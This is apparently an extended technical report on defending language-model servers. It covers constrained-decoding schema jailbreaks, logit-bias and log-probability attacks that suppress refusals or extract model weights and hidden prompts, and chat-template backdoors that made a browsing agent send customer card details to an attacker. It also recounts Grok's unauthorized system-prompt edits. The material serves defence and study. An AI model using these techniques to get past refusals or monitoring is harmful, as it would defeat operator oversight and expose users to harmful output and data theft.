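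Another gap in the study is that it didn't filter the replies. It counted an attack as successful if the prompt and schema passed their audits and the model produced a harmful reply. The replies were fluent and specific, so an output filter that extracts the text from the JSON fields should catch some of them. The researchers object that a schema can make a harmful reply look exactly like a record from a legitimate safety test, so a filter would either miss harmful replies or flag legitimate records. That is a serious problem for people who run such tests, but they are probably a small share of callers, and an operator could handle their accounts separately.

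### A defence inside the model

Circuit-breaker training redirects a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. The model can then stop mid-reply, unless a schema blocks the end-of-reply token. In that case it has to continue, and the defence can only make the rest of the reply less useful.

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with a version that had this training, using 50 harmful requests:

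| Attack | Success without circuit breakers | Success with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | 82% | 6% |
| Schema-only attack | 84% | 32% |
| Prompt attack and schema-only attack combined | 94% | 78% |
| Divided attack | 24% | 14% |

The divided attack did poorly mainly because a model this small often couldn't follow it. The schema-only attack fell from 42 successes to 16, a drop too large to be chance. The combined attack fell only from 47 to 39, and with so few requests the true drop could be close to zero or twice the one observed. The researchers did not measure the model's internal states, but they think the prompt attack keeps the model out of the state that circuit breakers detect, and the schema then commits it to answering.

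They found no sign that circuit breakers harm ordinary use when tested on schemas from *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a collection of mostly real-world examples. With circuit breakers, the share of replies that fit the schema changed by at most two percentage points at three levels of difficulty and rose from 48% to 54% at the hardest. The test did not check whether the replies were correct.

### Four proposed remedies

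Of the remedies that Zhang and colleagues propose, simple rules would need the fewest resources. A server could flag schemas that contain a lot of fixed text relative to their structure, or that have little to do with the prompt. The researchers don't test these rules, but they would probably catch the schema-only attack, which needs its content spelled out in the schema. But they would also flag questionnaires, quizzes and contract forms, whose permitted answers are often full sentences. One way to build the rules would be to count free bits, which separates the text that the caller dictated from the text that the model chose. The count would have to ignore braces and field names, because every schema dictates them.

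A schema audit is the best-supported remedy, at least for the schema-only attack, but it has two weaknesses besides the divided attack. First, it might flag legitimate schemas. A content-moderation service, for example, needs labels such as "violence" and "self-harm" in its schema, and the study reports no false-alarm rates for ordinary schemas like this. Second, an audit of the schema alone misses an attack in which the schema contains no harmful text but prevents the model from refusing a harmful request made openly in the prompt. A prompt filter has a good chance of catching that request.

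Training the model to stop, as circuit breakers do, needs no access to the schema and so would not block any legitimate format, but it depends on the model being able to stop. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) presents an alternative, CodeShield, for grammars that permit only program code. CodeShield teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in words when it can, and otherwise to write unrelated, harmless code. The training data pairs each of 2,000 harmful coding requests with five varied code samples, because a grammar could easily exclude a single standard response.

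On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeShield cut average attack success under a code grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%, while ordinary refusal training left it at 77.4%. On two other small models, ordinary training reduced success to about 46% and CodeShield to below 8%. When an attacker revised the grammar for up to ten rounds, success stayed below 13%. CodeShield lowered the share of ordinary programming problems that Llama 3 8B solved on the first try from 53.7% to 46.9%, but one Qwen model improved slightly. If a harmless request triggers the defense, the developer receives valid but irrelevant code with no notice of a refusal, and the response isn't included in the operator's refusal count.

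The remaining proposal is to reserve refusal or audit tokens that no schema can mask. Such refusals would break programs that assume every reply fits the schema, so developers have to handle them separately. Major providers already offer them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate refusal value when Structured Outputs launched in 2024.

That refusal value existed when Zhang, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, yet the schema-only attack succeeded on 96 to 100% of requests without an audit. A model that can refuse may still comply. One reason may be that the format itself makes refusal less likely. In a case study on Phi-3.5-MoE, the probability of a refusal was close to 100% for a plain harmful prompt and fell by about half when the reply had to be JSON. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o could refuse only at the start of a reply, but OpenAI has not published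 how its refusal mechanism works.

A server could instead check for a refusal before it applies the schema. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) generates a few tokens with greedy sampling, and samples at a high temperature only if they don't begin a refusal. A similar check before applying a schema would add a few tokens per request. It could reveal that the model would refuse the prompt without the schema, but it would miss harmful content in the schema unless the server also included the schema's text in the model's input.

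Audit tokens signal harm without interrupting the reply. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three small models to assign a higher probability to a reserved token whenever they produce harmful content. The server can read this probability without emitting the token and raise an alarm above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.1% for two models and 1% for the third. If the server reads the probability before applying the schema's mask and any logit bias, the caller can't suppress it directly. Legitimate formats would keep working, and false alarms would depend on the threshold. The researchers tested the method on prefilled replies, which resemble schema-dictated text, but not on schemas. Activation probes could provide a similar signal.

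### What providers have changed

Zhang, Li and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their findings in early 2025 and notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the vulnerability. Outsiders can't see what the companies changed internally, but their documentation describes some current controls.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes the refusal field and a finish reason for replies that a content filter cut short. OpenAI also limits a schema to 5,000 properties and 1,000 permitted values, with at most 120,000 characters across all names and values. That is enough for perhaps 20,000 words, so the limits do little to keep harmful content out.

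Anthropic had no comparable schema interface when Zhang, Li and colleagues chose their models. It introduced one as a public beta in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, the schema doesn't constrain the model's thinking before its answer, and callers can't combine JSON outputs with a prefilled reply. A schema field for the model's step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, so at least one safeguard responds to the schema's contents. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that, since Claude 4, classifiers can stop a reply partway through. Neither of the two attack studies covers Anthropic's models, so they don't measure how well these controls work. Anthropic also warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a dashboard of error rates won't show them.

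Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes the simplest control, which keeps schemas off until an organization's policy allows them. Customers who don't need schemas thus avoid the risk without an audit.

When schemas repeat, the operator can save work by storing an audit verdict and reusing it, but only if the full text of the schema is unchanged. Anthropic keeps compiled grammars for up to 24 hours and reuses them even if a name or description has changed. The grammar may be the same, but *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats the wording of field names as a way to instruct the model, so new wording needs a new audit. The monitor must also check each request for harm from the prompt and schema together, because a stored verdict covers only the schema.

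Schemas are also becoming less predictable. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes an engine for grammars that arrive at run time, whereas its predecessor had to compile them all in advance. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* extends a grammar even after the model has started its reply. An audit at the start of such a request would miss rules added later, so the monitor has to run again whenever the grammar changes.

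## Which request settings should a server refuse, limit or record?

A server does not have to accept every setting its engine supports. The operator can leave a setting out of the interface, restrict its range, allow it only for approved accounts, or allow it for everyone and record its value. The choice depends mainly on how easily the setting can override the model's refusal and whether honest callers have another way to get the same result.

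The choices below would suit a public service with a capable model. A company that serves only its own staff could be more permissive.

| Setting | Choice | Risk | Check | Legitimate use lost if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Restrict | Makes rare harmful replies more common | Reject values outside the range that safety tests covered | Varied drafts; more repeatable output |
| Top-k | Do not offer alone | Keeps improbable openings that top-p would drop | Require a top-p cut-off as well | Little, since top-p does a similar job |
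| Top-p | Restrict | Values near 1 keep improbable openings | Enforce a maximum | The widest variety in creative writing |
| Logit bias | Approved accounts | Can suppress a refusal; helps to extract model details | Look for biases on refusal words and the end-of-reply token | Banning a word; steering a classifier towards its labels |
| Log probabilities | Restrict | Reveal model details and hidden prompts; guide prompt attacks | Cap the number of tokens; compute the values before any bias | Confidence scores; research |
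| Prefilled reply | Do not offer | The caller writes past the point where the model would refuse | Reject conversations that end with an assistant message | Resuming a reply that broke off |
| Length limits | Restrict | A minimum keeps the model writing after a refusal; a high maximum ties up the server | Cap the maximum; refuse any minimum | Very long documents |
| Replies per request | Restrict | Packs many tries into one request | Count replies, not requests | Picking the best of many drafts |
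| Stop sequences | Record | The output filter reads a shortened reply | Filter the text before trimming it | Clean endings for programs that read the reply |
| Output schema | Record and audit | Can forbid a refusal or carry harmful text | Audit it with the prompt; cap its size | Reliable data for other programs |
| Custom sampling code | Do not offer | Can imitate every other setting, and runs on the server | Load only reviewed code, at start-up | Research on new sampling methods |

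These choices rest partly on judgment, because the studies of decoding settings and schemas measured how much those settings weaken refusals but didn't measure how much misuse falls when a provider removes them.

### When a range limit is too loose

A range limit helps only if it is narrow enough to protect refusals. Cutting the largest permitted logit bias from 100 to 5 would not be enough. In the earlier two-token example, at a temperature of 1, a bias of 5 still raises the complying token's probability from 2.9% to 82%. A limit of 1 would hold it to 7.6%, but a bias that small is nearly useless for banning a word. It is therefore better to restrict logit bias to approved accounts than to limit its range.

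Temperature is easier to limit because the operator can test the model across the whole permitted range. Some providers now permit only one value. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers an Anthropic model hosted on Amazon's cloud service, callers must leave temperature unset or set it to 1.0, leave top-p unset or set it to 0.99, and omit top-k.

Fixing the settings does not stop callers from sampling repeatedly. In the two-token example, the refusing token's probability of 97.1% is below a 0.99 cut-off, so the sampler would keep the complying token, and a caller who retried often enough would get it. Fixed settings do let the provider run its safety tests on the same configuration that callers use.

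### Logit bias combined with log probabilities

Logit bias and log probabilities reveal more about a model together than either does alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used both to recover the final layer of commercial OpenAI models available only through an API.

The method depends on how a model computes its logits. Just before the final layer, the model's internal state is a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this state *s* by a fixed matrix *W* to produce one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

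$$z = W s$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. One Llama model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so it computes the 32,000 logits for any prompt from only 4,096 numbers.

A tiny model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows why this matters. Its logits are points in three-dimensional space, but they all lie on one flat plane, because two numbers are enough to determine each point. Someone who collects the logits for several prompts can see that they never leave the plane, and so learns that the hidden dimension is 2. In general, if *Q* is a matrix that holds the logits for many prompts, then

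$$\text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the data. With more than *h* sufficiently varied prompts, the two sides are equal in practice. Rounding errors blur the count slightly, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where additional directions suddenly became negligible. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, they found it within one of the true dimension, 2,048.

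The orientation of the plane also partly reveals the final layer. The attacker recovers *W* multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, which is enough to locate the plane exactly but not to determine the axes that *W* defines on it.

Commercial interfaces returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but a caller could use logit bias to push any chosen token into that group and get its log probability too. OpenAI's existing limits on the bias, 300 tokens per request and values between −100 and 100, did not prevent this.

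Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and confirmed that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and confirmed that the method worked. The final layer is a small part of a model and can't be run on its own, but the hidden dimension is a clue to the model's size, which companies often keep secret.

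OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the disclosure, to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI's interface as still offering logit bias, greedy sampling and the log probability of the most likely token. A caller can still use these to infer another token's score, because the bias needed to make the model choose that token shows how far its score was below the top token's. This takes several requests per score, so it is slower and leaves more evidence in the records.

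An operator can make the combination of logit bias and log probabilities less useful to an attacker by computing log probabilities before applying any bias, as vLLM does by default. But vLLM can also return log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, in which case the attacker doesn't need the bias. An operator serving a private model on vLLM therefore also needs to cap how many log probabilities it returns.

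### Recovering a hidden prompt

Log probabilities also carry information about the prompt. Many services put hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, and those instructions affect how likely each token of the reply is. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to infer the prompt from log probabilities. Earlier work had used log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but for only one token of the reply. Since the logits for each generated token come from only *h* numbers, slightly more than *h* log probabilities capture all the information in them. This smaller representation let the researchers use many tokens.

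The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt word for word. The text-only method comes from earlier work and uses the model's replies without log probabilities.

| Type of prompt | Llama 2 Chat, text only | Llama 2 Chat, log probabilities | Llama 3 Instruct, log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the training data | 21% | 45% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 57% | 22% |
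| Conversations from an Anthropic data set | 1% | 10% | 5% |

A version that used more of each reply reached 51%, 60% and 13% on Llama 2 Chat. The log probabilities clearly added a lot, but the newer Llama 3 leaked less, which Nazir and colleagues attribute to its more thorough training in safety and instruction-following. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much a current commercial model would reveal.

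The text-only column shows that withholding log probabilities would not keep a prompt secret. An operator should assume that callers can recover some of a hidden prompt, and should therefore keep passwords and customer data out of it.

The method also needs a conspicuous number of requests when the interface returns only one score at a time. Nazir and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 log probabilities for each token of the reply. If each log probability took ten requests, one token would take 46,000, all with the same prompt but different biases. A monitor could easily recognize this pattern if it stored the biases. If it stored only the text, its records would show tens of thousands of identical prompts without the biases that explain the repetition.

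### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept

Anthropic has removed several settings since 2025. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Date | First model affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Callers can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefilled replies |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
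| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Callers cannot force the model to call a tool |

A tool is an outside function, such as a search engine, that the model can call. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers who previously forced tool calls to say in the prompt when a tool applies, and to use a strict schema if they need valid data. Output schemas have remained available through all of these changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the models released in November 2026 keep the restrictions on sampling, prefilling and forced tool calls but still accept schemas, except from organizations that manage their own encryption keys.

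These changes close routes that weaken refusals, but Anthropic does not cite safety as a reason for them in its advice to developers. It recommends using prompts to guide the model and says that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. In place of prefilled replies, it suggests schemas or instructions in the system prompt.

Anthropic's server now returns an error if a caller edits earlier parts of a conversation and then sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, unless the caller agrees to drop the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that such edits could make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning, and that people were using them for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

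Anthropic puts a watermark in text from several models so that others can identify it as AI-generated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lets callers change the temperature, top-p and top-k, but Anthropic warns that the watermark may be missing if they do. Anyone who later checks such text for a watermark would need a record of the settings to interpret a negative result.

OpenAI's rules vary more between models, and its *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports that GPT-5 nano rejected every temperature except 1. Another found that a chat version of GPT-5 accepted temperature, top-p and logit bias but refused to return log probabilities.

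A later forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, says that more of OpenAI's reasoning models accept temperature and top-p when the caller sets the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from "low" to "max", but not "none", and OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support "none" either. If the same rule still applies, callers cannot change the temperature on these two models. The forum posts give no reason for the limits, and it is hard to guess one from an unannounced rule that developers discover through error messages.

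A gateway between the caller and the provider can handle a setting differently from the provider. Anthropic's own interface returns an error when a caller sends a temperature to Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, silently ignores the value and completes the request, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This keeps old programs running, but a log of the incoming request could show a temperature of 0.5 that the model did not use. The gateway should therefore record both the requested value and the one that took effect.

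### Settings that exhaust the server

Some settings can disrupt a service without producing any harmful text. A request for many replies uses memory and computing time in proportion to their number. vLLM's *Security* warns that a very large number can exhaust the host's memory and keep the server from processing other requests. By default, vLLM rejects requests for more than 16,384 replies, and *Security* suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers. At the default limit, a caller who allows 1,000 tokens per reply can ask for about 16 million tokens in one request. A limit on total tokens per request would prevent this more directly than separate limits on the number and length of replies.

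Limits that protect memory do little against repeated sampling. In the two-token example, if a single request asks for 64 replies, there is an 85% chance that at least one begins by complying. A rate limit that counts requests would count all 64 as one attempt.

Long replies are mainly a financial risk on hosted services, which charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens per request at $40 per million, so the longest reply costs about $5. Someone with a stolen key can run up these charges on the customer's account. Thieves also send invalid length limits to test stolen credentials, so the operator should log rejected requests too.

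When a model reasons before it answers, Anthropic counts the reasoning towards the output limit, so a reply with a low limit can end before any visible text appears.

A small request can also use a lot of memory. vLLM accepts compressed embeddings, and a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes. A gateway that checks only the size of the request would let it through. vLLM reads the declared size before it expands the data, and by default rejects anything above 2 gigabytes. It has similar limits for images, audio and downloads. Operators can disable these limits by setting them to zero.

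A caller who sends a new, large schema with every request can use a lot of compute before the model writes anything, because the engine must compile each one. OpenAI limits schema size, which bounds this work. An operator could also limit compilation time and the number of new schemas per account.

The gateway should also fill in some settings itself. When an engine reuses stored work from an earlier prompt, the first token of the reply arrives sooner. In vLLM, a caller can therefore guess the start of another customer's prompt and use the response time to check the guess (CVE-2025-46570). vLLM cites research in which this worked almost perfectly with only eight matching tokens. Separate cache salts prevent the leak between customers, but vLLM does not add them by default. A gateway that serves several customers should attach a different secret random salt to each customer's requests.

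A caller can label an image or other media file with an identifier so that vLLM does not have to process the file again. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the second caller gets a reply based on the first caller's image. The gateway can prevent this by removing the identifier. vLLM will then identify the file by its contents, which takes some extra computation.

These gateway checks work only if callers cannot reach the engine directly. vLLM's API key does not protect every route to the model, so its maintainers recommend a proxy that exposes only the routes callers need.

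### Access for researchers and testers

Restricting settings also affects people who look for weaknesses. Outsiders can no longer vary the temperature on the newest Claude models as Hughes and colleagues did in their Best-of-N study. The loss is small for testing that service, because a weakness at unusual temperatures cannot harm anyone there if nobody can change the temperature. The loss matters more for research on why models refuse, and for models that another company serves with different limits.

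Losing log probabilities is a bigger problem for testers. In the two-token example, one request with log probabilities shows that the complying opening has a probability of 2.9%. A tester who can read only the text needs about a hundred requests to be fairly sure of seeing that opening once, and many more to estimate how common it is. Log probabilities can also help outsiders hold a service to account. Nazir and colleagues note that recovering hidden prompts could expose malicious ones.

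The usual reply is that providers can give ordinary callers a restricted interface and approved testers a fuller one. Anthropic already grades access to capabilities, offering Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it has verified, for example for cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers. But its migration guide gives the same sampling rules for both models, so verification does not restore the temperature setting. Anthropic also lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which accepted either a temperature or a top-p value. That access helps with historical comparisons but not with testing a current model.

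A provider can grade access by an account's age or history instead of requiring an application. When Anthropic restricted edits to earlier conversation, it began with accounts created after August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This gave existing customers time to adapt, though the restriction now covers every account on the newest models. A provider could offer log probabilities to accounts with a long, clean history. This would be cheaper than reviewing applications, but it would exclude new researchers and make old accounts more attractive to thieves.

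Requiring the provider's approval for testing also lets a company turn away its critics, or withdraw access after an unwelcome result. Better administration can't fix this, but published criteria and an outside body that handles applications would reduce the risk.

Key theft is easier to deal with. Anthropic now lets customers set an expiry date for a key and restrict requests to chosen network addresses. If a provider required both for accounts with extra settings, a stolen research key would be far less useful.

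## How does an operator know which configuration is running?

Schema audits and limits on request settings protect a server only while it runs the configuration that the operator tested. An intruder, a supplier, a careless colleague or a routine update can change that configuration without sending a prompt, so a text filter does not detect the change. The operator therefore needs a way to compare the running configuration with the one it approved.

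### What counts as configuration

The table lists the parts of a server that can affect a reply. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that alters a model's behavior.

| Part | Who can change it | What a monitor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their numerical precision | The supplier, whoever converts the files, anyone who can write to storage or reach the engine's update route | Hashes of the files that went through safety tests |
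| Chat template | The same people, and anyone who sets a different template at start-up | The developer's original, plus the operator's own approved edits |
| Default decoding settings | The supplier, through a file beside the weights; the operator, through start-up options | The values used in safety tests |
| System prompt | Product staff, and any code that assembles the prompt | The approved text, after assembly |
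| Adapters | Administrators, or any holder of the API key if the server loads adapters while running | A list of approved adapters |
| Routing rules | Infrastructure staff and automatic load balancers | The group of servers that each type of request should reach |
| Compiler flags and engine version | Engineers and outside software projects | The build that passed the tests, including flags left at their defaults |
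| Administrative endpoints | Anyone who can reach the server's port | A list of the routes that should respond |

Default decoding settings are easy to overlook because many downloadable models include a small file of recommended settings, which vLLM applies unless the operator chooses otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the file sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. With these values, the refusing token in the earlier two-token example has a probability of 99.7%, so the sampler discards the complying token and the model always refuses. If someone copies the weights to a new server without that file, vLLM uses a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off, and the complying token has a 2.9% chance of being sampled, even though the weights, prompt and request are the same.

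Weights are harder to compare than text. Developers mostly publish them at full precision, but Fogel and colleagues point out that volunteers produce many of the compressed versions people run. Compression changes the numbers, so a compressed file won't match the developer's hash. An operator can compress the original weights and record the hash of the result, or treat someone else's compressed version as a new model and test it again.

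### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three accidental faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system kept follow-up requests on the same server, so a user whose first request was misrouted tended to stay on the wrong one. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's,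 so a modest test on either platform would probably have found nothing. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by September 16.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on September 2.

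The third fault was in the sampler and went back to December 2024. Claude's models compute token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but a compiler flag, on by default, lets the TPU compiler carry out some steps in 32 bits, which suits the hardware better. Two steps can then give different results for which token is most probable. Probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005, for example, round to the same 16-bit number but remain distinct in 32 bits. When the results differed, the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed this at a temperature of 0 and added a workaround.

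On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. The servers used an approximate version of top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms varied with which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It reversed the change on all three models and switched to exact top-k, which was slightly less efficient.

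In the two-token example, the refusal is the most probable token, so losing it leaves only the complying token, as would a schema that forbids refusing. Anthropic reports lower quality and mentions no effect on refusals, but a fault of this type could affect them.

Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial deployments to a small group) missed the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer is still correct and the score doesn't change. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal complaints, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

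Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not examine many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. Anthropic kept the controls and promised better tools for investigating the reports users submit. It also added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on production servers.

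These accidents were fairly easy to notice because they affected ordinary requests and users complained. Someone who alters a server on purpose can limit the change to a rare phrase or a single customer, which benchmarks and complaints are unlikely to reveal. Quality tests that missed a fault in 16% of requests offer little protection against such a change. Comparing the running configuration with the approved one would expose an intruder's edit, provided the monitor covers the part that was edited. The same comparison would have missed the accidents, because Anthropic's own staff deployed the misconfiguration and the new sampling code, so both would have matched an approved configuration. An operator therefore needs the comparison to detect tampering and quality tests to detect mistakes.

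### Instructions hidden in chat templates

The template backdoor that Fogel and colleagues built is a deliberate change of this kind. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the hidden instruction, the altered template *T′* produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

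Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary test prompts cannot reveal the backdoor.

The eighteen models in the study came from seven families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. A triggered template could make models give wrong answers or add an attacker's web address to their replies. They added the address about 90% of the time when it was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was in encoded form, but never without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average because each engine runs the template before the model starts.

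The consequences are worse when the model can act. In a mock online shop, a browsing agent with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase normally. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered tasks on three models. The third model often used up its token budget on reasoning or focused on the user's task, so the researchers don't attribute its low rate to safety. On a second benchmark, a defense that added warnings to the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36% for one model, but the agent then failed every harmless task.

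*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on text classification, using an instruction to assign a chosen label whenever a trigger appeared. The attack's success rate reached 100% for some combinations of model and task but was no better than chance for others. Three commercial models followed the instruction more reliably than six open ones. The researchers couldn't alter the commercial models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt instead. Those results therefore measure how reliably the models follow instructions, not whether an outsider could tamper with the service.

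Both groups found that Hugging Face's scanners, which check uploaded models, did not flag altered templates. The scanners look for malware, unsafe file formats and similar threats, and a template that adds a sentence under some condition contains none of these. Wang and colleagues also gave 40 altered templates to GPT-4o, five times each, and it identified them as malicious in only 15 of the 200 checks. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. The question may have contributed to the misses, since an instruction to label a film review as positive doesn't look harmful. Asking whether the template contains any instruction that depends on the user's words would probably work better.

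Surveys suggest that such templates are rare in public collections. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined the metadata of about 156,000 models in GGUF, a common file format that bundles a model's weights with its template, and found nothing malicious. *Canary*, an audit of more than 130,000 templates, found 24 dangerous ones. Twenty could run code on a vulnerable server, and four contained hidden conditional instructions. At least one of those four was in a repository whose name suggests it was a test.

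Part of the disagreement may come from how the surveys handled duplicates. Hodgkinson's sorting left about 50 distinct templates to inspect, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in 1.8 million files in April 2026. A backdoored template is unusual by nature, so sorting for common patterns might filter it out. The larger count is still encouraging, because a platform could review every distinct template by reading only one for every 575 files.

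Fogel and colleagues propose two checks. One compares the downloaded template line by line with the developer's original. They consider this impractical at scale because many organizations edit templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. This objection is weaker for a single operator, which can approve its own edits once and receive alerts only about other differences. The other check looks for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a condition on the user's words, and text added to the system instructions when that condition is met. It would have flagged both poisoned files that the researchers checked, but an attacker who expects it can disguise the pattern. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither committed to a fix before publication.

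The comparison has to use the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*, one file can also hold several templates, such as one for conversations with tools and one for conversations without them, so the monitor has to check them all.

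A monitor could also catch a template backdoor when it activates. For each live request, it would apply an approved copy of the template to the same conversation and compare the result with the text the engine gave the model. The two texts match until the trigger appears, and then they differ by the hidden instruction. This check requires only text processing, without a second run of the model. Neither group tested it, and it would miss an instruction already in the approved copy.

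### Changes to Grok's system prompt

Staff edit system prompts much more often than templates, so there are more chances for mistakes and unauthorized changes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had three such incidents in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the change on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review of prompt edits, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, but did not name the person responsible. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized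 modification'*, xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, set up a team to respond to problems around the clock, and publish the prompts on GitHub.

In the third incident, less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced them to an update to other code, which put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. A review of edits to the prompt file can miss instructions that another program adds afterwards, so a monitor needs to compare the finished prompt with the approved version just before it reaches the model.

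Published prompts help outsiders only if they match the prompts in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that an instruction xAI blamed for the July replies does not appear in the history of its published prompts. He suggested that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when deploying it. US lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had introduced in a July letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

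Most companies don't publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found published prompts at two of the eight developers it covers, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps but not those that other companies write when they use its API. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which gives regulators a text to compare with what the service later runs.

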